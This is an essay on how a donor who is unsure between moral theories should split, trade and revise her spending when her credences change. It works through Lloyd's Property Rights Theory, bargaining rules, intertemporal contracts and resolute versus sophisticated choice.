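Cora owes T1 nothing, so she may cut its share of her spending whenever she has good reason to. But when her credence in T1 falls from 0.6 to 0.3, it isn't obvious how much she should cut, or what should happen to any deals the theory-agents made under her old credences.

### Three rules for the second instalment

When the philosopher's argument appears, Cora has spent 30 units on health care and 20 on future generations, and another 50 are about to arrive. She could keep to the original percentages, divide the new money according to her present credences, or apply those credences to the whole fund, including what she has already spent. Under the third option, health care should get 30 of the 100 units. It has already received 30, so all 50 new units go to future generations.

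| Rule | Second instalment (health care / future generations) | Whole fund | Second instalment if her credence in T1 falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 30 / 20 | 60 / 40 | 30 / 20 |
| Current credence | 15 / 35 | 45 / 55 | 0 / 50 |
| Lifetime catch-up | 0 / 50 | 30 / 70 | 0 / 50 |

Fixed shares would help clinics plan, but Cora would have to keep spending 60% of her money on T1 even if she became certain it was false. She could never spend anything on a theory she first heard of after the first instalment. Only an owner such as Ana is due a share that stays fixed despite such changes.

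Lifetime catch-up produces the same payments as the forged trust deed case, where Ana owed Ben from the first instalment. But Cora didn't overpay T1, so she can't justify catch-up as recovering a debt.

A better justification is that money she has already spent may still be doing good. Suppose again that, according to each theory, only its own cause matters and the good done grows with the logarithm of the money spent, on a common scale. If Cora pays for hospitals and sea walls that last, what counts is the total she has ever spent on each cause. By maximising expected choiceworthiness, she would choose the *h* that maximises

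0.3 log(30 + *h*) + 0.7 log(70 − *h*),

which is 0, just as catch-up requires. If she pays for things that are used up within the year, such as medicines, earlier spending is irrelevant. She then maximises 0.3 log *h* + 0.7 log(50 − *h*), which gives 15, as the current-credence rule does.

Catch-up can also cause large swings in payments. If Cora's credence in T1 went back up to 0.6 before a third instalment of 50 units, health care would receive 30, 0 and 50. Under the current-credence rule it would receive 30, 15 and 30, which would be much easier for a clinic to manage.

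### Endowments, trade and contracts

Lloyd's Property Rights Theory is a version of the current-credence rule, but the credences determine what each theory-agent starts with, not what Cora ends up buying. At each decision, the agents can spend their shares, trade them, or make contracts about later decisions. Once they have made all the deals they want, Cora should do whatever their actions add up to.

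Lloyd illustrates trade with Kathleen, who is planning her career and her donations. Two theory-agents split her working hours and money in proportion to her credences. One thinks the world most needs her donations to global health charities, and the other thinks it most needs her to research climate change. The health agent therefore sells some of its hours to the climate agent for all of the climate agent's money, including its wages. As a result, the share of her career that Kathleen spends on climate research is larger than her credence in the climate agent's theory, and she gives everything she can spare to global health. If she starts out in debt, each agent inherits a proportional part of the debt.

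Often a range of deals would benefit both sides, so the theory needs a way to choose one. Lloyd tentatively uses a rule he calls Position Maximin. It excludes deals that leave an agent worse off than no deal, and deals that could be changed to help one agent without hurting another. Each agent then scores a deal by the fraction of the remaining deals that are no better for that agent, and the rule picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. If two agents want to move in opposite directions along a line of deals, the rule picks the midpoint. The rule uses only each agent's ranking, so it also works for theories that don't evaluate risky options by averaging.

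An agent can also pay another not to do something. In an online discussion of the paper, Lloyd points out that an agent has a reason to stop a project that is harmful according to another theory, because it could be paid to stop. A commenter replies that this invites extortion, since an agent might threaten to do something it barely cares about. The model partly prevents this, because bargaining starts from what each agent would do without a deal, so an empty threat earns nothing. But an agent whose favourite project is harmful by everyone else's standards can still demand payment, however small the credence in its theory.

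Some changes of mind do not affect shares. Suppose Cora moves her credence of 0.4 from T2 to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness, T1 would lose much of its influence, but under the Property Rights Theory, the new version's agent starts with the same 40%. Lloyd accepts this because he doubts that theories share a scale for measuring what is at stake. If they do, his theory leaves out an important difference in stakes.

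### The contract in "Risk"

Contracts about the future are harder to handle, because the person's evidence or credences may change before the contracts fall due. In a case that Lloyd calls "Risk", a person has 100 units of money that she must spend immediately and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later, which she would also have to spend immediately. She has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, here called P and Q. The table shows how much good each theory says a unit does when spent on each of four things.

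| Good | When she can buy it | Value on P | Value on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Now | 2 | 1 |
| H | Now | 1 | 2 |
| I | Later | 1 | −6 |
| J | Later | −16 | 1 |

If the theory-agents make no deal, each spends its half on the good it prefers, so the person buys 50 units each of G and H, and then 50 each of I and J if the second payment arrives. P's agent strongly wants to avoid the purchase of J, so it offers to buy H instead of G now, which makes the outcome 50 points worse according to P and 50 points better according to Q. In return, Q's agent promises to switch some of its later spending from J to I.

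Each unit that Q's agent switches from J to I adds 17 points on P and subtracts 7 on Q. Since the second payment has a 20% chance of arriving, the expected gain on P is 3.4 points per unit and the expected loss on Q is 1.4. P's agent gains from the deal if the switch is larger than 50/3.4 = 14.71 units, and Q's agent gains if it is smaller than 50/1.4 = 35.71. Position Maximin selects the midpoint, 25.21. P's agent would buy 50 units of I anyway, so the contract requires the person to buy 75.21 units of I and 24.79 of J if the second payment arrives.

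If the money does come, Lloyd asks what the agents would have agreed to had they known from the start that it would, rather than taking the obvious course of honouring the contract. P's agent would then have gained from any switch larger than 50/17 = 2.94 units, and Q's agent from any switch smaller than 50/7 = 7.14 units. The midpoint is now 5.04, so the person should buy 55.04 units of I and 44.96 of J.

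### Running the past again

Lloyd applies the same treatment to changes in credence. His full rule works as follows:

1. The person lists every choice she has faced in her life, up to and including the present one.
2. For each choice, she divides the resources she had among the theory-agents by her present credences, even if she had different credences at the time.
3. She gives the agents her present evidence about the world from the beginning.
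4. She imagines them spending, trading and making contracts, all of them sure that any contracts about choices still to come will be enforced.
5. She now does whatever the agents do in the last choice on the list.

At the next choice she discards the model and builds a new one, so an old contract no longer binds the agents. If they would make the same contract again, it has the same effect as before.

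Lloyd's reason is that it would be inappropriate for a person to be governed by "the dead hand of her past credences". He imagines that T1's agent gives up some resources now in return for some of T2's later, and that the person then moves much of her credence from T1 to a third theory, T3. It would be odd if T1 could still collect in full after she had largely rejected it. When she reruns the past with her new credences, T3's agent owns much of what T1's agent once owned. T3's agent might make the same deal, and then T2's agent must repay it for resources that T1's agent gave up. If T3's agent has no interest in the deal, T2's agent owes nothing for the resources it received.

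Cora's theory-agents have nothing to trade, so when she recalculates her past decisions with her new credence of 0.3 in T1, she gets 15 units for health care and 35 for future generations in each instalment. She should therefore divide the second instalment 15/35. The rule applies her new credence to the first instalment but doesn't require her to make up for what she actually spent. Lloyd says the same about mistakes. If a person failed to do what the model recommended yesterday, others can reproach her, but the failure doesn't change what she should do today.

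### Repricing the insurance

The contract in "Risk" is a kind of insurance, with Q's agent as the insurer. Lloyd objects to honouring it because P would benefit from the person's earlier ignorance. But P's agent gave up 50 points on the first purchase in return for this benefit, and would have got nothing back in the 80% of cases where the second payment never came.

Rerunning the past cuts the payout to exactly a fifth, from 25.21 units to 5.04. This payout would have been fair if the loss had been certain, but no householder would buy fire insurance on those terms. By P's standards, the expected value is 0 with no deal and about 36 with the original contract. If the person buys 100 units of H now and only 55.04 units of I later, the expected value is −50 + 3.4 × 5.04, or about −33. So by following Lloyd's rule both times, she does worse by P's standards than if the agents had never traded.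 P's agent still accepts the deal because, in the model, it believes that the contract will be enforced.

The person gave P half her credence throughout, so it is hard to see why she should want a procedure that treats P this way, even if P can't be cheated. She has learned that the money came, but that has no bearing on whether P is true.

The dead-hand argument is more convincing for changes in credence. The person in the earlier example has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and is waiting for a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. Each theory-agent is certain that its own theory is true, so each thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the paper will favour it. Both would welcome a bet in which the loser hands over 10 of the next 50 units, since each expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units. If the paper favours T1, its agent starts with 30 units and wins 10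 more. The person would then have to spend 80% of her money on a theory in which her credence is 0.6, because of a bet between two imaginary agents. When she runs the past again, the agents already know the paper's result, so they don't bet and she spends 60% on T1.

The agents' certainty also affects whether they want the person to study ethics. In *Wheeling and dealing*, an early sketch of the bargaining approach, Plant (2022) considers someone with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 who suspects that further study would leave her at 0.5 in each. The agent with the larger share would then have a reason to oppose further study. But if she expects to end up at 0.5 on average, her current evidence should already put her at 0.5.

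When the person's expectations are coherent, each agent should favour study. In the paper's example, if T1 is true, her credence in it will be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, up from 0.5. The same holds for T2. Since each agent is sure its own theory is true, each expects study to raise her credence in that theory. Lloyd makes the point with an infallible oracle. In his example with the goods X, Y and Z, the two agents can get 900 points each by agreeing to buy only Y. Each thinks the oracle would endorse its theory and let it spend everything on its favourite good, for 1,000 points, so each would give up to 100 points to consult it.

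### What the later version keeps

The later theory by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and colleagues keeps the endowments and the contracts but drops the rest. It replaces Position Maximin with Nash's bargaining rule and, for simplicity, covers only moral theories that measure how much better one option is than another. It has no rule for credences that change between decisions. If Cora applied it afresh to her second instalment, it would give her 15/35, as Lloyd's original theory does.

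The two versions can give different results when a deal covers more than one decision. Kaczmarek and his co-authors discuss Jenny, a character from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Her credence is split evenly between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. On the utilitarian theory, killing the one is slightly better and funding work on extinction risk is much better. On the common-sense theory, killing is much worse and helping the homeless is slightly better. If she treats this as one decision, the theory-agents make a deal, and she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk. If she treats it as two decisions, the theory-agents have nothing to trade within either one, and they deadlock both times.

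Kaczmarek and his co-authors propose that a person's options at any moment are the plans she can then decide on. Jenny can decide on both matters together, so she should do what the deal requires. Few people could decide now on a plan for the rest of their lives, so the model stays manageable.

But suppose Jenny lets the two die on Monday and doesn't have to choose a charity until Tuesday. If she builds a new model of her options on Tuesday, it contains only the donation, because she can no longer decide anything about the killing. The utilitarian agent has then made its concession and gets nothing in return. Lloyd's original rule avoids this problem by including Monday's choice in the new model. If her credences haven't changed, the agents make the same deal again and the money goes to reducing extinction risk. If her credence in utilitarianism fell to 0.1 overnight, they might not. So including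 past choices can preserve a deal as well as cancel it, and a rule that leaves them out needs some other reason for Jenny to carry out the second half of her plan.

### Theories that save

The current-credence rule is patterned in Nozick's sense, and trade between theory-agents can upset the pattern, just as the payments to Chamberlain did, even if Cora's credences stay the same. If T1's agent gives T2's agent 10 units of the first instalment in return for 15 units of the second, T1's agent gets 45 units of the second instalment and T2's agent gets 5, rather than 30 and 20. Cora must either allow this and give up the pattern, or restore the pattern by undoing the trade.

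Saving has the same effect. Suppose Cora's credences remain 0.6 and 0.4. T1's agent spends its 30 units at once, while T2's agent invests its 20, which double to 40 before the second instalment arrives. With their shares of the new money, T1's agent has 30 units and T2's has 60. If Cora now divides all 90 by her credences, T1's agent gets 54 and T2's gets 36, so 24 units move to the agent that saved nothing.

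A commenter on Lloyd's paper objects that this is unfair to theories that invest, because they subsidise the ones that spend, and an agent that borrows can pass part of its debt on to the others. Lloyd's rule may not have this result, because with unchanged credences T2's agent would make the same investment when Cora reran the past, and so could perhaps keep the proceeds. "Risk" doesn't settle the question, because the person in that case can't save anything.

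The real problem is that Cora could end up with a bad plan, not that T2 is treated unfairly. If T2's agent expects her to redivide its savings, it will spend its 20 units immediately, because they would grow to 40 if saved and it would keep only 40% of that, or 16. Saving would be worthwhile only if the money grew by a factor of more than 2.5, or more than 10 for a theory with a credence of 0.1. Cora would therefore miss an investment that is better than spending now according to T2 and that costs T1 nothing. The agents could all agree to save, but some of them may have urgent projects.

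Letting each agent keep whatever it saves would solve this problem but create another. If Cora's credence in T2 fell to 0.01, T2's agent would still have 60 units, and she would have to spend most of her money on a theory she barely believed. The commenter doesn't want this either, and considers compromises in which savings affect an agent's share but changes in credence can still reduce them.

### Two attempts at a repair

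Suppose the credences in three theories change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Because of past saving and spending, the agents' shares of wealth already differ from the old credences. One way to adjust the shares is to multiply each agent's share by the ratio of its theory's new credence to its old one, then rescale the shares to sum to 1. Another is to add the change in each theory's credence to its agent's share. The table shows the results of both methods for two sets of starting shares.

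| | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Credence after | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Holdings if B has saved a lot** | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After multiplying | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| After adding | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| **Holdings if B has spent a lot** | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| After multiplying | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| After adding | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.30 |

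Multiplying changes C's holding even though Cora is as confident in C as before. With the first set of holdings, the products are 0.24, 0.33 and 0.30, which add up to about 0.87, so rescaling raises C's holding to 0.34. With the second set, they add up to 1.11, and C's holding falls to 0.27. Multiplying also never helps a theory whose agent has nothing, however plausible the theory becomes, and it pushes an agent already in debt further into debt when the credence in its theory rises.

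Adding the change in credence to each agent's holdings doesn't affect C's agent and works well for the first set of holdings. With the second set, B's agent would owe 0.05 of the total, although it had money beforehand and Cora's credence in B is still 0.2. Cora could prevent the debt by transferring only 0.05 to A's agent, but then B's agent would have nothing, which the commenter also wants to avoid.

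The commenter suggests averaging the two methods, or letting the theory-agents vote in advance on how to share out their wealth when credences change. A vote might favour the more popular theories, unless the agents voted without knowing how much credence and wealth each had.

Both repairs start from the idea that an agent's past thrift should count in the agent's favor. That would be right for Ana and Ben, because a person's savings belong to her. Cora has to choose between the repairs by asking which one leads her to spend money best, which depends on how good her investments are and how much her credences are likely to change. She should mostly leave savings alone if her credences seldom change and good investments are common. If she changes her mind every year, she should redivide the savings more often, because otherwise she will spend most of her money on theories she no longer believes.

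### The cost of fixed yearly budgets

If Cora tried to avoid these complications by giving each theory a set amount every year and forbidding trade, she would waste money even if credences never changed, according to the essay *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. The essay infers a funder's relative values from the grants she makes and the ones she turns down. In one year, her choices might imply that a unit of good in one cause is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in another. The next year, with the same budgets but different opportunities, her choices may imply quite different values.

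Suppose that in the first year, one more unit of Cora's money would add 10 points on T1 if she spent it on health care, or 2 points on T2 if she spent it on future generations. In the second year, the figures are 4 and 5. If she moves one unit to health care in the first year and one unit back in the second, she does 10 − 4 = 6 points better on T1 and 5 − 2 = 3 points better on T2. She can't do this with fixed yearly budgets, so her spending is worse by both theories' standards than it could have been.

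This objection doesn't require a common scale, since each sum uses only one theory's points. Gustafsson makes a similar but more general argument that My Favourite Theory can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every theory. His argument also applies to other rules that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation and the Borda rule, which scores an option by its place in each theory's ranking.

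Contracts would let Cora's theory-agents make the two transfers, but *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* treats trading as a hack because the exchange rate would depend on arbitrary things such as how stubborn each side was. It recommends that a funder instead decide how much she values progress in each cause, then move money between causes until the last unit of money does equal good in each. This is good advice if she can make the comparison, but the essay describes such estimates as fairly advanced for global health, only beginning for animal welfare, and very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. Someone who splits her money because she thinks T1 and T2 have no common scale can't follow the advice, so trading may be the best she can do.

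### Loans, wagers and default

Trades across years are loans, and the borrower may not repay them. In the foundation with a department for each worldview, suppose Farah has a project that is possible only this year. She borrows 10 of Emil's 30 units and promises him 15 next year. If the board's credences don't change, Emil will have 20 units this year and 45 next year, instead of 30 in each.

Farah may be unable to repay Emil if the board loses confidence in her worldview. Suppose the board's credence in it falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the lost 0.3 goes to a third worldview with its own department. Farah's budget next year is then 5 units, so even if she hands over all of it, Emil gets 55 units over the two years instead of the 60 he would have had without the loan. If the 0.3 had gone to Emil's worldview instead, his budget next year would have been 45 units, and Farah's 5 would have brought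 his two-year total to 70. So a theory that lends is most at risk from changes that favour a third theory.

She may also be unwilling to pay. If a new epidemic threatens millions of people when the debt is due, she may sincerely believe that stopping it matters more than keeping her promise to Emil. The board can make her pay, as is usually possible in a foundation with a single budget, but independent donors who swap donations have no one to enforce their agreement.

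These risks are worse with wagers. Farah might offer Emil 5 units this year in return for 15 next year if the climate is warming faster than expected. They needn't disagree about the chance of this, because her money may do more good if warming is fast. But suppose she is confident that warming will be fast, so she takes 5 units from Emil now and promises him 20 if it turns out to be slow. If her worldview includes that prediction, the evidence that makes her lose the wager will also lower the board's credence in her worldview, so she will owe Emil the 20 units just when her budget has shrunk.

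The prospect of one theory losing credence can also make another theory's agent less cooperative. Plant supposes that theory-agents are entitled to shares of a person's present and future resources, and argues that a stronger agent therefore has a reason not to override a weaker one, since it may want something from the weaker one later. But if T1's agent expects Cora to abandon T2 soon, it has little to lose by refusing to compromise now.

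If T2's agent borrowed 10 units from T1's agent before Cora's credence in T1 fell, Cora is both borrower and lender, and only she can decide whether to enforce the loan. Repaying 15 units would raise health care's part of the second instalment from 15 to 30, but she now has a credence of only 0.3 in T1, the theory that recommends health care. Nobody could complain if she cancelled the loan, whereas Emil could complain to the board if Farah didn't repay him.

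## Keeping or revising a plan when moral credences shift

Nobody could complain if Cora cancelled a loan between her theory-agents, but she may still have her own reason to honour it, because people who drop their plans halfway often do worse by their own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly, even though each choice seems to serve them well.

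### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In the mid-1950s, the economist Robert Strotz described people who plan their spending over several years and later reject the plan, even though everything has gone as they expected. In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond gave the example of a man tempted by an addictive drug. The man would most like to try it and then stop, and he would rather never start than become an addict. But once he has tried it, he will want to carry on.

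A naive chooser follows the plan that looks best now, without foreseeing that he will later abandon it. He tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes addicted. A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and picks the best plan he will actually carry out, so he never starts. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends resolute choice, in which the chooser carries out the plan he adopted even though his later preferences favour abandoning it, so he tries the drug and stops.

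Sophistication seems to be rare. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) ran an experiment on how people deal with such conflicts between earlier and later preferences. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated.

The addict has learned nothing that would justify his new preference, so resisting it seems sensible. It is less clear that Cora should resist changing her plans, because she is changing them in response to a good argument she has read.

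### The deal in "Priorities"

In Lloyd's case "Priorities", theory-agents make a deal that covers two purchases. Suppose Cora has 100 units to spend on Monday and another 100 on Tuesday, and a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. The table shows how much good a unit does according to each theory.

| Good | When she can buy it | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Monday | 10 | 1 |
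| E | Monday or Tuesday | 2 | 2 |
| F | Tuesday | 1 | 10 |

If the theory-agents make no deal, Cora buys 50 units each of D and E on Monday, then 50 each of E and F on Tuesday. This is worth 10 × 50 + 2 × 100 + 1 × 50 = 750 on T1, and also 750 on T2. But Monday's purchase matters more on T1, and Tuesday's more on T2. If T2's agent lets Cora buy only D on Monday, and T1's agent lets her buy only F on Tuesday, the result is worth 1,100 on both theories.

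In Lloyd's version, her credences never change. Suppose instead that after she has bought 100 units of D, she reads an argument that moves all of her credence to T1.

```
Monday
├─ Deal: buy 100 D
│    └─ Tuesday, certain of T1
│         ├─ keep the deal: buy 100 F      T1: 1,100   T2: 1,100
│         └─ break the deal: buy 100 E     T1: 1,200   T2:   300
└─ No deal: buy 50 D and 50 E
     └─ Tuesday, certain of T1
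          └─ buy 100 E                     T1:   800   T2:   350
```

If Cora is naive, she makes the deal on Monday, expecting to buy F, and breaks it on Tuesday. This outcome is the best of the three on T1 and the worst on T2, where it is 50 points worse than if the theory-agents had never traded. If she is resolute, she buys F as planned. If she is sophisticated and thinks she would break the deal, she can't make it, because T2's agent has no reason to give up 50 points for a promise Cora won't keep. She then ends up with 800 and 350, which is worse on both theories than the resolute outcome.

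Lloyd's own rule, which reruns the past with her present credences, tells her to buy E on Tuesday.

### Why a maximiser keeps her plans

If T1 and T2 share a scale, Cora could maximise expected choiceworthiness instead of splitting. On Monday, a unit of D is worth 5.5 on average and a unit of E is worth 2, so she buys D. If her credence in T1 on Tuesday is *p*, a unit of F will be worth *p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 9*p*, while E will still be worth 2. So she should buy F if *p* is below 8/9 and E if it is above. She can work this out on Monday and plan accordingly, so when she becomes certain of T1 and buys E, she is following her original plan.

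This holds for any maximiser who updates her credences by Bayes' rule and doesn't change how she compares the theories. According to Bayes' rule, her credence in a theory T after she learns some evidence *e* should be P(T and *e*)/P(*e*), using her earlier credences. On Monday, she evaluates the plan of choosing option *x* if she learns *e* by adding up

P(T and *e*) × (the value of *x* on T)

for all the theories. On Tuesday, having learned *e*, she does the same sum with P(T and *e*)/P(*e*) in place of P(T and *e*). Every option's total has been divided by the same number, so their order is the same as before.

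The comparisons between theories have to stay fixed, however. Suppose Cora gives the theories equal variance, but recalculates each day using only the options she still has. On Monday she compares four plans for spending all her money. T1's scores for the plans have the same variance as T2's, and buying D and then F comes out best. On Tuesday she can choose only between E and F. Per unit, E is better by 1 point on T1 and F is better by 8 points on T2, but her method makes these differences count equally. She therefore switches to E once her credence in T1 passes 0.5, whereas on Monday's scale she would switch only once it passed 8/9.

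A proportional splitter can abandon her plan after an equally small change. If her credence in T1 rises to 0.6 and she divides Tuesday's money accordingly, she buys 60 units of E and 40 of F, for a total of 1,160 on T1 and 620 on T2. Compared with keeping the plan, she gains 60 points on T1 and loses 480 on T2, even though she hasn't misjudged the evidence. The deal had given T2's agent control of Tuesday's purchase because the stakes were so high on T2. Her rule for dividing the money ignores the stakes, so it returns most of that control to T1's agent.

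### Expecting to change one's mind

Some changes of preference are easy to predict. Many people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so they plan to start saving next month and then put it off when next month comes. According to Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, a sophisticated person with this bias correctly expects to give in to such temptations.

Cora can't predict her changes of credence in the same way. If a paper is equally likely to raise her credence in T1 from 0.5 to 0.6 or lower it to 0.4, the average is 0.5, where she is already. In general, the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of evidence is, must equal her present credence:

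Σ P(*e*) × P(T and *e*)/P(*e*) = Σ P(T and *e*) = P(T).

So with a credence of 0.5 in T1 on Monday, she can give at most an even chance to becoming certain of T1 on Tuesday.

Each theory-agent has a different expectation, because it is certain that its own theory is true. Call Cora's present credence in that theory *c* and her later credence *c*′. If the theory is true, evidence that would raise her credence in it is more likely to turn up, by a factor of *c*′/*c*. Her average later credence is then the average of *c*′² divided by *c*, which equals

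*c* + (variance of *c*′)/*c*.

For the paper, this again gives 0.52, so both agents expect their shares to grow, although the shares must still add up to 1.

A bookmaker could exploit this. Suppose he sells T1's agent a ticket that pays 10 units if the paper favours T1, and T2's agent a ticket that pays 10 units if it favours T2. Each agent thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning, so it values its ticket at 6 units and will pay 5.5. Cora's fund has then paid 11 units and will get back 10, whichever theory the paper favours.

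The agents' certainty can also prevent good deals. Suppose everyone in "Priorities" knows a paper will settle on Tuesday whether T1 or T2 is true. T2's agent is sure it will control all of Tuesday's money, so it expects 1,150 points (50 + 100 + 1,000) without a deal and turns down the deal worth 1,100.

If the agents shared Cora's expectations about her own future credences, neither would buy a ticket, but this obvious repair would undermine Lloyd's account of why she should study ethics. In his example of the infallible oracle, each agent wants her to consult it only because the agent is certain of being right. An agent that shared her doubts would see equal chances of 1,000 and −1,000 points, because the oracle might hand all her money to the other agent. Since that agent can get 900 points by agreeing to buy only Y, it would give up as much as 900 points to keep her from finding out which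 theory is true.

In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, interviewer Robert Wiblin suggests that even confident advocates of a worldview might oppose further reflection. If their worldview has a quarter of the money and is already running out of good projects, getting the whole budget might only double the good it does, so they might not want to risk the share they have. Cotra finds this slightly odd, since it means being afraid of better conclusions.

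With Wiblin's figures, an advocate who was certain of a worldview would have little to fear from Cora's reflection. Suppose the good the worldview does grows with the square root of its budget, so that four times the money does twice the good. Cora's credence in it is 0.25 and is equally likely to rise to 0.4 or fall to 0.1. If the worldview is true, the chance of a rise is 0.5 × 0.4/0.25 = 0.8, and the good it does will increase by about 14% on average. The advocate should oppose reflection only if extra money would be nearly useless to the worldview. If money beyond a quarter of the budget did no good, the advocate would expect a loss of 12%.

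### The case for resolute choice

The best argument for resoluteness is that it makes some good plans possible. Suppose that in "Priorities" Cora will read the paper between Monday and Tuesday, and that it will move her credence in T1 to 0.6 or 0.4. The table shows each policy's average value according to each theory, assuming that theory is true.

| Policy | On T1, if T1 is true | On T2, if T2 is true |
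|---|---|---|
| Make no deal | 752 | 766 |
| Make the deal, then redivide Tuesday's money | 1,152 | 716 |
| Make the deal and keep it | 1,100 | 1,100 |

If the theory-agents expect her to redivide the money, T2's agent will refuse the deal, since it would get 716 instead of 766. A sophisticated splitter can then get only the first row. A resolute splitter gets the third row, which is far better on both theories, and this comparison doesn't require a common scale.

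Philosophers also use money pumps to argue for planning ahead. A money pump is a series of trades, each attractive when offered, that leaves a person with what she started with but less money. Lloyd mentions that critics have used them against a rule called My Favourite Option, which tells a person to choose whichever option she thinks most likely to be best. Suppose she divides her credence equally among three theories that together produce the kind of circular ranking that causes problems for a moral parliament, with two of the three ranking A above B, two ranking B above C, and two ranking C above A. If she has A, she will pay a unit to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, which leaves her with A again and 3 units poorer.

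This happens only if she is naive. If she knows which offers are coming, she can see that accepting B would lead her to pay for A, which she likes less than C. She therefore pays once and stops at C. So money pumps are a reason to think ahead, but they don't show that anyone should carry out a plan she no longer prefers. The deal in "Priorities" is better evidence for carrying out such a plan, because the sophisticated splitter foresees everything and still does worse.

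### Acting on a theory one rejects

If Cora is certain of T1 on Tuesday, being resolute means spending 100 units on F, for the sake of a theory she is now sure is false, when E would do twice as much good. She already has the 100 units of D and will keep them if she buys E, which weakens the defence that she benefited from being someone who keeps her plans. Nobody gave anything up because they were relying on her, as another person might have if she had made the deal with him.

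The strength of this objection depends on how good her new evidence is. Suppose a paper is certain to identify the true theory. If T1 is true, she will learn this, and breaking the deal gets her 1,200 points on T1 instead of 1,100. If T2 is true, she will learn that and buy F anyway. So a policy of breaking the deal when the paper supports T1 is better if T1 is true and no worse if T2 is. Keeping the deal would help by T2's standards only when T2 is false.

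Less reliable evidence leaves some chance that the theory it opposes is true. If the paper is right nine times out of ten, her credence in T1 will become 0.9 or 0.1. If T1 is true, the policy of breaking the deal when the paper supports T1 gains 0.9 × 100 = 90 points on average. If T2 is true, the paper has a 0.1 chance of misleading her into buying E, which loses 800 points, so the policy loses 80 points on average. If the theories share a scale, she should break the deal when the paper supports T1, though only by a small margin. After the weaker paper that moves her credence to 0.6, she should keep it.

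A resolute hedger would therefore do well to decide beforehand which discoveries will end the deal, and to commit to that plan rather than to buying F. A maximiser's plan already includes such conditions. Someone who can't compare the theories has to choose the conditions by judgement, but she could reasonably decide that the deal ends if she becomes nearly certain of one theory and continues after smaller changes in her credences.

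### Coherence across times and across people

The arguments for keeping a plan assume that Cora on Monday and Cora on Tuesday ought to act as a team. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, ask when they should. The usual argument that a person's credences should fit together over time involves a bookmaker. Suppose she is 40% confident that a Mars rover will launch and 30% confident that it will land safely, so she should be 75% confident of a safe landing if it launches. If she learns of the launch but becomes only 50% confident of a safe landing, a bookmaker who makes bets with her before and after can ensure that she loses money.

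David Christensen replied in 1991 that a bookmaker can do the same to a married couple. Suppose a man thinks there is a 25% chance of rain and his wife thinks there is a 50% chance. He bets $3 against the bookmaker's $1 that it will stay dry, and she bets $2 against the bookmaker's $2 that it will rain. If it rains, he loses $3 and she wins $2. If it stays dry, he wins $1 and she loses $2. The couple lose a dollar either way, but they don't have to agree about the chance of rain. Christensen concluded that the argument doesn't show that a person has to agree with her past self either.

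Easwaran and Stern hold that there is rational pressure to cohere when those involved share a goal and can coordinate. If a couple are shopping for one dinner, and she buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic while he buys a roast to eat by the fire, they have made a mistake together, because they wanted the same thing and could have talked. Two rival fossil hunters may reasonably bet on opposite theories, since neither cares whether the other is right. Two mathematicians who can't communicate because of the Cold War aren't irrational if they fail to combine their results. Both conditions come in degrees, and they apply in the same way to several people and to one person at different times.

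Cora's theory-agents are like the couple buying the bookmaker's tickets, except that the agents don't share a goal. Each cares only about what its own theory recommends, so neither has made a mistake. But the fund is Cora's, and she wants to do what is right whichever theory is true, so the lost unit is a reason for her not to follow the model in such cases.

She also has this aim on both Monday and Tuesday, and she remembers on Tuesday what she planned. Easwaran and Stern are writing about credences, but their two conditions seem to support keeping the deal after the weaker paper, since redividing the money would defeat an aim that she has on both days. They don't support keeping it whatever happens. If she updates correctly and becomes certain of T1, her credences on the two days are perfectly coherent, and the shared aim of doing right now favours E. (The biblical Saul, who changes his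 deepest values on the road to Damascus, is a different case. Easwaran and Stern think he may reasonably regard his earlier self as a competitor.)

This account makes the boundary between persons less important to rationality than people usually suppose. Easwaran and Stern consider an objection based on separateness. Suppose two people have credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in some claim, and we measure error by squared distance from the truth. Their total error is 0.52 whether the claim is true or false, and it would fall to 0.50 if they both moved to 0.5. The objection is that one of them would become less accurate so that the other could become more so. Easwaran and Stern answer that one person already makes such trades among her beliefs about different things, and that people working on a joint project can make them too.

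The answer is reasonable for colleagues, but it doesn't extend to property. If Ana and Ben share the goal of looking after their mother, buying her two beds and no wheelchair might be foolish. That would give them a reason to talk to each other, but it wouldn't entitle either of them to spend the other's share.

### A bargain over the size of the universe

The most extreme deal proposed for theory-agents concerns the size of the universe. Suppose that on T2 the future matters in proportion to how many lives the universe can support, while on T1 only people alive today matter. Cora has 50 units to spend, 30 for T1's agent and 20 for T2's. She thinks the universe is equally likely to be small or large, and on T2 a unit does 1,000 times as much good if the universe is large.

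T2's agent could offer T1's agent all 50 units if the universe is small, in return for 39 of them if it is large. T1's agent would then have either 50 or 11 units, an average of 30.5 instead of 30. The average value on T2 would rise from 10,010 to 19,500, so both agents should accept the deal. If astronomers then find that the universe is small, T2's agent gets no units.

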